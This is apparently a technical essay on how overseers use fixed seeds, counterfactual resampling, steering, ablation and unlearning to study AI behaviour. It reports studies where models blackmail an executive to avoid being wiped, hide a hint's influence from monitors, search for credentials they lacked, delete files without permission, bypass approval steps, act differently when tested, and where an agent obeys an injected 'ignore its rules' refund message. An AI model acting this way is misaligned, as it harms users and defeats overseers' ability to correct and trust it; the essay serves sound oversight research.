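This supports a claim about one run but gives little evidence of how often the edit matters. In runs where the original model chooses A, the edited model still chooses A five times in six. An overseer who tried only one seed would probably see no change and might wrongly conclude that the edit did nothing.

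In a longer text, the first token that differs is the most informative. After that, the two runs have different contexts, so later differences reflect both the edit and the effects of the first changed token. The seed also fixes the noise by position, so if the edited model inserts one extra token, every later token shifts by one position and is sampled with different noise. Overseers should also run the unedited model twice with the same seed before comparing runs, because rounding differences can change a token even without an edit.

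### Samplers with the same probabilities

Two samplers can give every token the same probability and still disagree about what an edit would have done to a particular run. Suppose the software draws one number and divides the range from 0 to 1 in the order A, B, C. With a draw of 0.55, the original model chooses A and the edited one chooses B. If the software lists the tokens in the order A, C, B, the same draw takes the edited model to C, although the edit left C's probability unchanged. Among the runs in which the original model chose A, the edited model would choose as follows:

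| Sampler | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One draw, order A, B, C | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| One draw, order A, C, B | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gumbel-max | 83.3% | 15.2% | 1.5% |

No amount of data on how often each token appears could show which row is right. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, argued for the Gumbel-max rule because it has a property they call counterfactual stability, which means that an edit can replace one outcome with another only if it multiplies the second outcome's probability by a larger factor than the first's. The one-draw method can violate this condition, depending on the arbitrary order of the list.

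Other samplers are stable too. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) proposes choosing among possible mechanisms by a measurable standard, such as how precisely they estimate an effect. The choice is a serious difficulty for anyone studying patients or markets, because nobody knows how nature draws its random numbers. It is less serious for a boxed model, because the overseers know which sampler ran and can use it again. Even then, their result describes the model together with that sampler, while the change in probabilities describes the model alone.

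### Recovering the noise behind an existing text

When overseers have a text but not the seed, they can't recover the exact noise, but each chosen token limits what the noise could have been. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses these limits to generate noise that could have produced the text. At each position, the method draws a total (log-probability plus noise) for the chosen token and a lower total for every other token. It then subtracts each token's log-probability to get the noise.

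If A won with the original probabilities above, the method might draw totals of 0.40, −0.30 and −1.50. Subtracting the log-probabilities (−0.51, −1.20 and −2.30) gives noise of 0.91, 0.90 and 0.80. With the edited probabilities, the totals become 0.22, −0.01 and −1.50, so A wins again. A different draw could give B, so overseers need to repeat the procedure to see how often A still wins.

Ravfogel and colleagues borrow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals. Editing a model and sampling new text is an intervention, which shows what the edited model generally does. A counterfactual is how one existing text would have read if the edited model had written it with the same noise.

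The researchers used counterfactuals to look for side effects of several kinds of edits to two small models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. The original model continued 500 Wikipedia openings of five words each, and the researchers generated the counterfactual version of each continuation. An edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome should leave nearly all of this text unchanged. Measured by the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, this edit and a similar one about koalas altered about 10–15% of the text, and the other kinds of edits altered more. Training the model to follow instructions, for example, turned an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player.

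For 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome. Some also changed unrelated details, such as the museum's supposed founder. These results are a reason to be cautious about edits that look precise, but the measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because one different token early in a sentence can change all the words after it.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, studied the easier case in which the software records the noise as it generates the text. This takes very little extra memory, because the software can store the random number generator's state and recompute the noise later. This is another reason to save the state during the run.

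### Comparing two models on the same noise

Testers often want to know whether an edited model does better or worse than the original over many questions. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give both models the same noise on each question, a method they call coupled generation. The idea is older than language models, and *Scoring What Matters* (2026) traces it to a simulation technique called common random numbers.

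Sharing the noise doesn't change either model's average score, but it can make the difference between them less variable. If $R$ and $R'$ are the two scores on a question, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R - R') = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(R') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, R')$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(R, R')$, is positive when the two models tend to be right or wrong together. If the models use separate noise, it is zero on any given question.

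Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model is right 60% of the time and the other 70%. With separate noise, the variance of the difference between their scores on a run is $0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45$. With shared Gumbel noise, the models disagree only in the 10% of runs where the better one is right and the other wrong, and the variance falls to $0.10 - 0.01 = 0.09$. The testers need a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

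The measured savings are smaller. Coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions. The saving reached 75% for very similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones. An overseer would therefore benefit most when comparing a model with a lightly edited copy.

Sharing noise affects results that count wins. In the example with two answers, the weaker model wins 18% of the comparisons and loses 28% with separate noise, but wins none and loses 10% with shared noise. The gap is 10 points either way, but a ranking of several models by win rate can change. When GPT-4o judged answers to 500 questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a compressed copy of it tied for first with separate noise, while the original alone came first with shared noise. Overseers can avoid this ambiguity by comparing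 average scores.

Both models should use the same seed on a given question, but the seed should change from question to question. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports that when every question in a multiple-choice test used the same seed, the shared noise pushed a Qwen model's answers towards the same letters. The proportions of A, B, C and D had 11.8 times the variance expected from independent answers. A tester could easily mistake this pattern for a property of the model.

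### Which sentences change the answer

To learn what the model tends to do, overseers keep the text up to a saved point and vary the seed. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this with the reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote before answering maths problems. The study used ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because resampling can't show an effect on an answer that never varies. For each problem, it used one correct and one incorrect solution.

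At each sentence they ran the model 100 times from just before it, letting the model write something else. They compared the final answers with those from 100 runs that kept the sentence, and counted only replacements whose meaning was clearly different. If $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ with the sentence and $p'(a)$ is its probability without it, the sentence's importance is

$$\sum_a p'(a)\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

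The importance is zero when the sentence makes no difference. If the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, the importance is about 0.38. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in a solution of that length takes about 14,000 continuations.

Sentences that set out a plan or questioned an earlier step mattered more than calculations and recalled facts. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, had ranked calculations highest. But a plan can make an answer almost certain before the model calculates it. When asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, the model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The multiplication was correct, but the plan was wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits.

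Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to each sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, so the two methods measure rather different things.

### Testing a stated motive

Resampling can also test whether a model's stated reason for an action contributes to that action. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant that afternoon. Many models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning often includes statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

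The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled 100 times at every sentence. A simple comparison showed little difference between types of sentence, partly because a model often repeats a deleted idea later in its reasoning. So they kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts.

Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than for any other kind. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 is a shift of three or four percentage points. Sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect. In these runs, the statements about survival look more like a justification for a decision with other causes, although a reader of the transcript would naturally have blamed self-preservation.

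Macar and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the models lack a drive to survive. A model could represent such a motive in its activations without writing it down, and resampling text wouldn't remove the motive. They also studied one scenario closely, so the result may not apply to others.

Overseers who want to change a model's reasoning, for instance by adding a doubt about the plan, would do better to resample until the model writes one itself. Sentences the researchers wrote by hand had little effect on blackmail, and the model often ignored them. Doubts and similar thoughts that the model had produced in context reduced blackmail much more, and some eliminated it.

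Some influences can't be removed by deleting a single sentence. In another experiment, the researchers told a model that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and collected 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the model's reasoning into a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time, and ran the model 100 times after each addition. The wrong answer usually became gradually more likely as they added sentences. Across the runs, models given the hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that they reconsidered less. A monitor that checks for one dishonest sentence could miss this kind of influence.

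### Finding the step that caused a failure

The same approach works for agents, with actions in place of sentences. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and issues the refund. The decision causes the damage, even though the damage happens in the last step. On one collection of failed runs, the best method identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time.

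An overseer can return to a step, substitute another action and let the agent continue. If the agent now succeeds, the new action may have helped, or the agent may have been luckier. *ReplayRCA* (2026) distinguishes the two with a placebo, which replays the original action at the same point and continues with new random numbers. If the agent succeeds in 60% of runs with the new action and 45% with the old one, the substitution raised the success rate by 15 percentage points.

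*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that fixed a bug after reading the test file but failed in a second run after reading the documentation. The paper uses such pairs of runs for training but warns that a single pair can't establish what an action caused.

### How many reruns a rare behaviour needs

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $q$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is

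$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

For a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, 100 runs give a 63% chance. To reach 95%, overseers need

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99} \approx 298$$

or about 300 runs. The general rule is $3/q$, so a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000. The reruns must use different seeds, since 300 runs with the same seed are one run repeated 300 times.

If 300 runs show nothing, the overseers can be fairly confident that the rate from that saved point is below about 1%. But even at a rate of one in 10,000, a million similar conversations would produce about 100 cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes the related point that low probabilities on individual prompts can add up to a substantial risk across a deployment.

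A method called importance sampling can reduce the number of runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers steered a model's activations to create a version that produced harmful responses more often, then corrected for the change. If $P(x)$ is the probability of response $x$ under the original model and $Q(x)$ is its probability under the steered one, the estimated rate is

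$$\hat q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{harm}(x_k)\,\frac{P(x_k)}{Q(x_k)}$$

where $\mathrm{harm}(x_k)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely under the steered model therefore counts as a thousandth of a case. The researchers could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimate will tend to be too low if the steered model rarely produces the kind of harm that the original would.

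A saved point also fixes the prompt, so replaying from it may miss dangerous behaviour that only an untried prompt would trigger. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the rate of severe responses over a defined range of prompts. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever the researchers could compare the two, but the researchers had no such check for much rarer behaviour.

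### Who supplies the random numbers

Overseers can draw these conclusions only if all the randomness comes from an explicit seed, as Babcock and colleagues required. Otherwise, a rerun with the same seed could diverge for reasons unrelated to the overseers' change. A model that could influence or predict its random draws could also make a sample of its behaviour unrepresentative. The seed should therefore come from outside the model and stay out of its context.

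When a task requires an agent to make a random choice, such as which records to audit, the overseers can provide a random-number tool and record what it returns. This is better than asking the model to make up a choice. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that "random" strings written by language models are measurably different from truly random ones.

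### Environments with their own randomness

An agent's environment may also need a seed. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) set seeds for the whole run, each episode and the environment in its experiments with agents that learn about simulated worlds. It also sent a seed to the company that ran the language model, but the model's sampling was only as repeatable as the company allowed.

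Even in a fully seeded simulation, the same event can get different random numbers in two runs. Suppose a simulated shop uses its fifth random number to decide whether a customer cancels an order. If the edited agent sends one more message than the original and the shop uses a random number to answer it, the sixth number now decides the cancellation. The customer may then behave differently only because the number changed. The overseers can prevent this by giving each event its own seed, so that the customer's decision uses the same random number in both runs.

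Overseers can't fix the seed for a real customer or a live market, and a recording covers only the original run. A simulated customer can supply the missing replies, but those replies depend on the simulation's assumptions, including how it models noise. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) explains that even someone who knows the probability of every change in an environment may be unable to tell what would have happened after a different action, because several noise models can fit those probabilities. With the same seed, overseers can still learn how their edit changed the agent's first action that differs between the runs. To learn what would happen next in the outside world, they need either many runs in a realistic copy or an assumption they can defend.

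## Suppressing a concept or skill in a trained model

Overseers can also use a fixed seed to compare runs that differ only in a change to the model. They might weaken a concept to see whether some behaviour depends on it, or remove a skill so that the model can't use it. Chess is a harmless example of both a concept and a skill, because a model can mention chess and play it.

### From steering to deleted weights

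The mildest operation is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

Here $r$ is a direction for chess, scaled to a length of 1. Researchers might find it using texts about chess and similar texts about draughts, as they would for a probe. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. In May 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to mention the bridge in answers on almost any subject.

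Suppose an activation is $h = (3, 4)$ and the chess direction is $r = (0.8, 0.6)$. The amount of chess in the activation is $r \cdot h = 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8$. Steering with $\alpha = -2$ changes the activation to $(1.4, 2.8)$, which contains 2.8 units of chess. Steering subtracts the same 2 units at every token, so a token with only 0.5 units ends up with −1.5, which may be unlike anything that occurred in training.

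Directional ablation avoids this by removing exactly the amount that is present:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

For the same activation, the calculation is

$$h' = (3, 4) - 4.8 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (3, 4) - (3.84, 2.88) = (-0.84, 1.12)$$

The new activation has no chess component, since $0.8 \times (-0.84) + 0.6 \times 1.12 = 0$. An activation that already had no chess component does not change.

If $r$ is the difference between two group averages, this operation makes the averages equal. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that once the averages are equal, no linear probe can predict which group a text belongs to better than a constant guess, by the usual measures of fit. A nonlinear classifier may still tell the groups apart, and so may the model's later layers, which are also nonlinear. The guarantee covers only the texts used to compute the averages.

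Overseers can make the deletion permanent by changing the weights. A weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream turns its input $x$ into $Wx$. They replace it with

$$W' = (I - rr^{\mathsf T})W$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. In the example,

$$I - rr^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying this by $(3, 4)$ again gives $(-0.84, 1.12)$. The overseers have to change everything that writes to the stream, including the table that supplies each token's first vector. The stream then never contains any chess along $r$, and the model needs no special software while it runs. They should keep the original weights, because nobody can recover the deleted part from the new ones.

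The most local operation is to set individual weights to zero. If $L$ is a measure of the model's error on chess problems, then zeroing a weight $w$ changes the error by roughly

$$-w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Researchers can estimate how much removing each weight would hurt the model's chess, doing so for every weight at once, and then zero the weights with the largest estimated effect to check. The estimate is poor for large changes, and few weights serve only one purpose. A weight that helps the model keep track of squares on a chessboard might also help it keep track of cells in a spreadsheet.

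### Suppressing the recognition of tests

If overseers worry that a boxed model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the obvious concept to suppress is that of being tested. Anthropic tried this on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic first measured how often such recognition occurred in its automated audits, in which another model plays the user in invented scenarios. It excluded scenarios that mentioned evaluation, then looked for signs of awareness in the model's text and in the verbalizer's descriptions of one token at the start of each turn. It found awareness in 7.6% of turns and none in 83.0%, and 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model never mentioned a test. For comparison, Anthropic found awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns from its own coding sessions.

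They then built three directions, each from a pair of prompts. The first pair contrasted an agent that recognises a test with one that doesn't, the second contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted an agent that acts differently when watched with one that doesn't. They subtracted each direction at every layer and every token at a strength of 0.1, meaning the subtracted vector was about a tenth of the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Subtracting more began to produce degenerate text, so the experiment could weaken the concept but probably not eliminate it.

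The model mentioned tests less often and behaved somewhat worse. The largest change was that it cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. It also became slightly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and slightly more deceptive, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with its recognition of tests suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

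Similar experiments on other Claude models gave similar results. On Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions than before, but still called it modest. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 makes the increases harder to interpret. The researchers used a tenth of the earlier strength, 200 scenarios, and five control directions unrelated to tests, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

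Only the direction for acting differently when watched clearly reduced mentions of tests and increased misbehaviour. The control directions had no consistent effect on mentions of tests, so the drop is good evidence that this direction is related to tests. But the controls also changed the rate of misbehaviour, by comparable or smaller amounts. Part of the extra misbehaviour may therefore come from any disturbance to the activations, which makes it weaker evidence about what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it.

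A direction can also represent more than the concept it is named after. One of the three directions used on Mythos 5 came from a single pair of sentences, one describing the assistant as undergoing a test in a simulated conversation and the other describing it as having a conversation. Aranguri and Bloom, two outside researchers, had found that steering with this direction might also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and Anthropic saw the same effect in some of its experiments. If the steered model agrees to a doubtful request, the added friendliness could be the reason.

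A related experiment on a different version of Mythos 5 had a clearer outcome. During training, part of the model's reward on some coding tasks depended on how another model judged its behaviour, and the verbalizer's output often indicated that the model was aware of being graded. When the researchers suppressed directions for this awareness, three habits became less common: describing small decisions as judgement calls, advertising its own good conduct, and announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. The model's reward for behaviour also fell, with the largest drop when they suppressed the direction most specific to exploiting a grader. The code seemed largely unaffected, although the researchers didn't measure this.

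They also tested this without changing the activations, by editing the prompts to look more like ordinary use. The three habits again became less common, but the verbalizer showed at most a modest drop in awareness of the grader. Awareness is evidently one of several causes of the habits.

### Controls for an ablation

The results on Mythos 5 show why overseers need to repeat any suppression with directions that should make no difference. For steering, they can simply add a random vector of the same length at the same layers. They should repeat this with several vectors, since any one might happen to affect the behaviour.

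Directional ablation needs more care. A random direction in a space with $d$ dimensions usually contains very little of any given activation. The average squared amount is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r \cdot h)^2\big] = \frac{\|h\|^2}{d}$$

Ablating a random direction from an activation with 10,000 numbers and a length of 100 typically removes about 1 unit. If ablating the chess direction removes 10 units, the random ablation will look harmless because it changes so little. A fairer control removes an unrelated concept that is about as strong in the same activations, or adds random noise as large as what the chess ablation removed. The direction Anthropic produced from sentences about trains is a control of the first kind, because it has some meaning.

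Overseers also need tests of general ability. If a model's score on chess problems falls from 60% to 10% but its arithmetic score also falls from 90% to 40%, the overseers have damaged the model and learned little about chess. Tests of closely related skills, such as draughts or reading coordinates, are more sensitive to unintended damage than a broad exam in which chess is one subject among fifty.

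They should also test the target in more than one form. A model that no longer uses the word "chess" may still play well when given only the moves. A concept the model can talk about and the skill of the same name may depend on different activations, as in the Spanish example from Gurnee and colleagues. Fitting a new probe after the ablation also helps, because the old probe will fail even if the information remains in other directions.

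### Losing the caution along with the danger

Suppressing a dangerous concept can make a model less careful, because the model may rely on that concept to recognize when to be careful. If somebody deleted the concept of an allergen from a cooking assistant, it would probably keep suggesting peanuts but stop warning people about them.

During internal use, an earlier version of Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it lacked so that it could finish a coding task. A sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. Anthropic replayed the episode many times with this feature suppressed or amplified, and both changes reduced the searching. With the feature suppressed, the model didn't consider searching for credentials and tried to complete the task by ordinary means. With it amplified, the model often flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue.

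Suppression therefore made the model safer in this episode. But in some other settings, moderately amplifying such a feature made misbehaviour more common, and amplifying it further caused refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the risky action and its badness. On this account, moderate amplification brings the action to mind, and stronger amplification also produces something like guilt. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature support this, as all were unpleasant and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". However, even these were only slightly similar to it, with a cosine of 0.13, where 1 means identical.

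If this is right, suppressing the feature can prevent the model from thinking of a risky action itself, but when the user has already spelled out the action, suppression may remove only the model's objection to it. Anthropic didn't directly compare these two cases.

Experiments with emotions and character traits give better evidence that a loss of caution makes a model more aggressive. Researchers collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. They cut each session just before the destructive step and let the model continue under steering. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model reason less before acting and take more destructive actions. Directions for frustration, paranoia, caution, analytical thinking and perfectionism had the opposite effect.

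The results compare adding a direction with subtracting it, so the model was more destructive with paranoia subtracted than added. An overseer who found signs of paranoia in a boxed model's activations might want to suppress them, but doing so could make the model more reckless. In sessions without steering, pleasant emotions were also stronger and unpleasant ones weaker in the activations before destructive actions than in those before harmless pauses for thought.

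On Mythos 5, suppressing the direction for acting differently when watched most affected whether the model accepted authorisation it couldn't verify and whether it bypassed approval steps. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often identified the problem in its reasoning, but then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its final answer. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may do more to make the model act on a concern than notice one.

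Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that in 13 open chat models, refusing harmful requests depended largely on a single direction in each model's activations. An edit meant for something else could easily disturb that direction, so overseers should test a model's refusals after suppressing any concept or skill, even one that seems unrelated to safety.

### Why a readable concept may not be a useful control

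Since a probe may read something that the model doesn't use, pushing on its direction may do nothing. Let $s$ be the score of the correct answer and $g$ the list of its derivatives with respect to the numbers in the activation. A small push of size $\alpha$ along $r$ changes the score by about

$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\,(g \cdot r)$$

Training a probe does not use $g$, so even an accurate probe can give a direction along which a push has no effect. For example, if $g = (0, 5)$ and the probe's direction is $(1, 0)$, their dot product is zero and the push does not change the score. A push of the same size along $(0.6, 0.8)$ would change the score by $4\alpha$.

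Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested how often this happens as a model trains. He used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. He tested eight saved copies of each of six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, for a total of 48 test cells. In each cell, he trained probes on four kinds of simple question, such as questions with distracting cues or with an answer that went against the model's usual preference. He then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured how much this raised the correct answer's score relative to its nearest rival's.

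For comparison, he pushed the same activations by the same amount in random directions. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the random effects and $e$ is the effect of the probe's direction, the result is

$$z = \frac{e - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A value between −2 and 2 counts as no detectable effect. The probes were nearly perfect in all 48 cells, with an AUROC of at least 0.990, but their directions had no detectable effect in 43 of them. In four cells, all within the first 2,000 training steps, the push made the correct answer less likely. It made the correct answer more likely in only one cell, the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had gone by step 16,000. If the random effects follow a bell curve, about two of the 48 cells would fall outside the range by chance, so the five exceptions may not mean much.

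The models' own answers show that the information was present before anything used it. At step 1,000, the largest model's answers had an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing, while a probe on its activations was almost always right. The probe was probably reading something about the prompt carried in the model's residual stream. By the end of training, the model had learned to answer the questions, with an AUROC of 0.909, but pushing its activations along the probe's direction still made no difference. By then, the activations' typical size along that direction had grown 57-fold.

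These results are a good reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as evidence of control, but they don't show that steering rarely works. Xun, the paper's only author, changed one layer in one simple way, on questions with fixed answer formats, in models that are small by current standards. His measurements were also less precise for larger models, so he could have missed small effects. A repeat on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

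The emotion directions in Mythos Preview changed behaviour reliably. One difference is that the researchers tried many candidate directions and singled out the groups with a consistent effect. Overseers who want to control a behaviour should choose directions in the same way, then check them on new examples, because the best of many candidates will look more effective than it is. They also have to repeat the work for each version of a model, because Anthropic found that a single feature's effect often changed during the later stages of training, even when researchers could still identify the feature.

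### Self-repair

An ablation can also fail because other parts of the model compensate for the ablated part, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose one attention head, a unit that brings in information from earlier tokens, adds 3 points to the score of the best chess move. When the overseers ablate it, the score falls by only 1 point, because a later head that normally adds nothing now adds 2 points. It adds them when the move is missing from the residual stream.

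*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) shows that GPT-2 small can keep a skill after the attention heads that mainly perform it are disabled. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the name. When the researchers ablated all three, the correct name's lead over the wrong one shrank by only about 5%, because backup heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name.

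McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by switching off random parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore cannot be the only cause of self-repair. After they ablated one attention layer, a later one often compensated. They also found late layers that normally lower the score of the leading token, and that lower it less when an ablation has already weakened it.

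Some self-repair happens because a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard length before calculating the scores. If chess contributes 3 to one number in that vector and everything else contributes 4 to another, the vector $(3, 4)$ has a length of 5 and becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$ when rescaled to a length of 1. Without chess, $(0, 4)$ becomes $(0, 1)$, so everything else counts for 25% more even though the rest of the model behaves the same. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, reported that this rescaling can make up for up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied considerably between prompts.

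So a part may be important even if removing it changes nothing. To check, overseers can measure what the part adds directly to the scores, or ablate it together with its likely backups. The number of combinations grows quickly, though. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Deleting a direction at every layer is less vulnerable to backups, since it also removes whatever they write along that direction, but a backup can still use a different direction.

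### Finding the weights behind a skill

Directions cut across everything the model writes to the stream. Parameter decomposition tries to divide the weights themselves into parts that each do one job. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}$$

Piece $c$ measures how much of $v_c$ is in the input and writes that amount of $u_c$ to the output. If one piece handled chess, the overseers could subtract it from $W$. This would not change the matrix's output for any input with no component along $v_c$, whereas deleting a direction from the output can affect every input.

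There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, and most are meaningless. The method therefore trains a small network to estimate how important each piece is for each input, from 0 to 1. It multiplies every piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the model's output to stay the same, so a piece can be shrunk by any amount or removed only if its importance is 0. Training also favors low scores, so that the model relies on as few pieces as possible for each input. Because many pieces shrink at the same time, the method is less likely to score two backups as unimportant just because the model still works when only one of them is removed. The experiments used small models with known mechanisms, so they don't show whether chess skill can be separated this way in a large language model.

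OpenAI researchers have tried to make the weights easier to separate from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, which leaves each part connected to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task. These sets were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

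The team tested each set of parts by ablation in both directions. The model could still do the task when they fixed every part outside the set at its average value, and it failed when they ablated only the parts inside the set. This is stronger evidence than most ablations provide, because it rules out a backup elsewhere in the model. However, the researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They also linked a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, and the preliminary results suggest that the method could help explain models that developers already have.

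A third approach edits existing models directly and separates memorised text from more general skills. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) describe it in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. The loss is the model's prediction error, and its curvature is how sharply the error rises when somebody moves the weights away from their trained values. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights, the rise is roughly

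$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$$

where $H$ is a table of curvatures averaged over many texts.

Suppose a model has learned a general skill, grammar, and has also memorised one famous chess game. Changing the weights for grammar might give a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, for an average of 1. Changing the weights that store the game might give a curvature of 100 on the text that contains it and 0 on the other 999, for an average of 0.1. Memorised material therefore tends to lie in directions that are nearly flat on average, even though each memorised item depends heavily on them.

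The researchers removed the flattest parts of some weight matrices. The edited models recited much less memorised text, including text that nobody had targeted, and their logical reasoning held up well. They got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a source to consult, perhaps because these abilities also depend on narrow, specialised weights. The method could help a developer stop a model from reproducing private documents. It is less suited to removing a dangerous skill, because such a skill may be a general ability, like grammar.

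### Unlearning after training

Developers can also leave it to training to find the right weights. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a given piece of knowledge or skill. In the simplest version, they train the model to predict chess texts badly and other texts well:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{chess}}$$

The chess error can grow without limit. If training continues for too long, it can keep improving the total by making the chess predictions worse and worse, and this may ruin the rest of the model.

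Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed changing the activations instead. For chess, their method would minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{chess}}\,\|h - c\,u\|^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\,\|h - h_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

The first part moves activations on chess texts towards a random direction $u$ with a fixed length $c$, and the second keeps all other activations close to their old values $h_{\text{old}}$. The researchers applied this to hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. Scores on multiple-choice questions on these subjects fell close to chance, while general knowledge barely changed.

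A model that scores poorly after unlearning may still have the knowledge in its weights. Training makes whatever change reduces the error most easily, which may be to block the path from the knowledge to the answer rather than remove the knowledge. Brief retraining can then reopen the path. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) found that a very small amount of further training restored most of the abilities that unlearning had apparently removed.

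It isn't always obvious whether retraining has restored old knowledge or taught the model something new. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They divided a set of unrelated facts into two parts, made the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on the first part and tested it on the second. Because the facts are unrelated, the first part doesn't contain the answers to the second, so any answers that return must have survived in the weights. For facts learned during the model's original training, accuracy on the second part returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

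Skills need a different comparison, because practice on some chess problems helps with others. The overseers can train a similar model that never learned chess and see how long it takes to learn. If the model whose chess skill was suppressed recovers after 50 games and the other one needs 50,000, most of the skill was still there.

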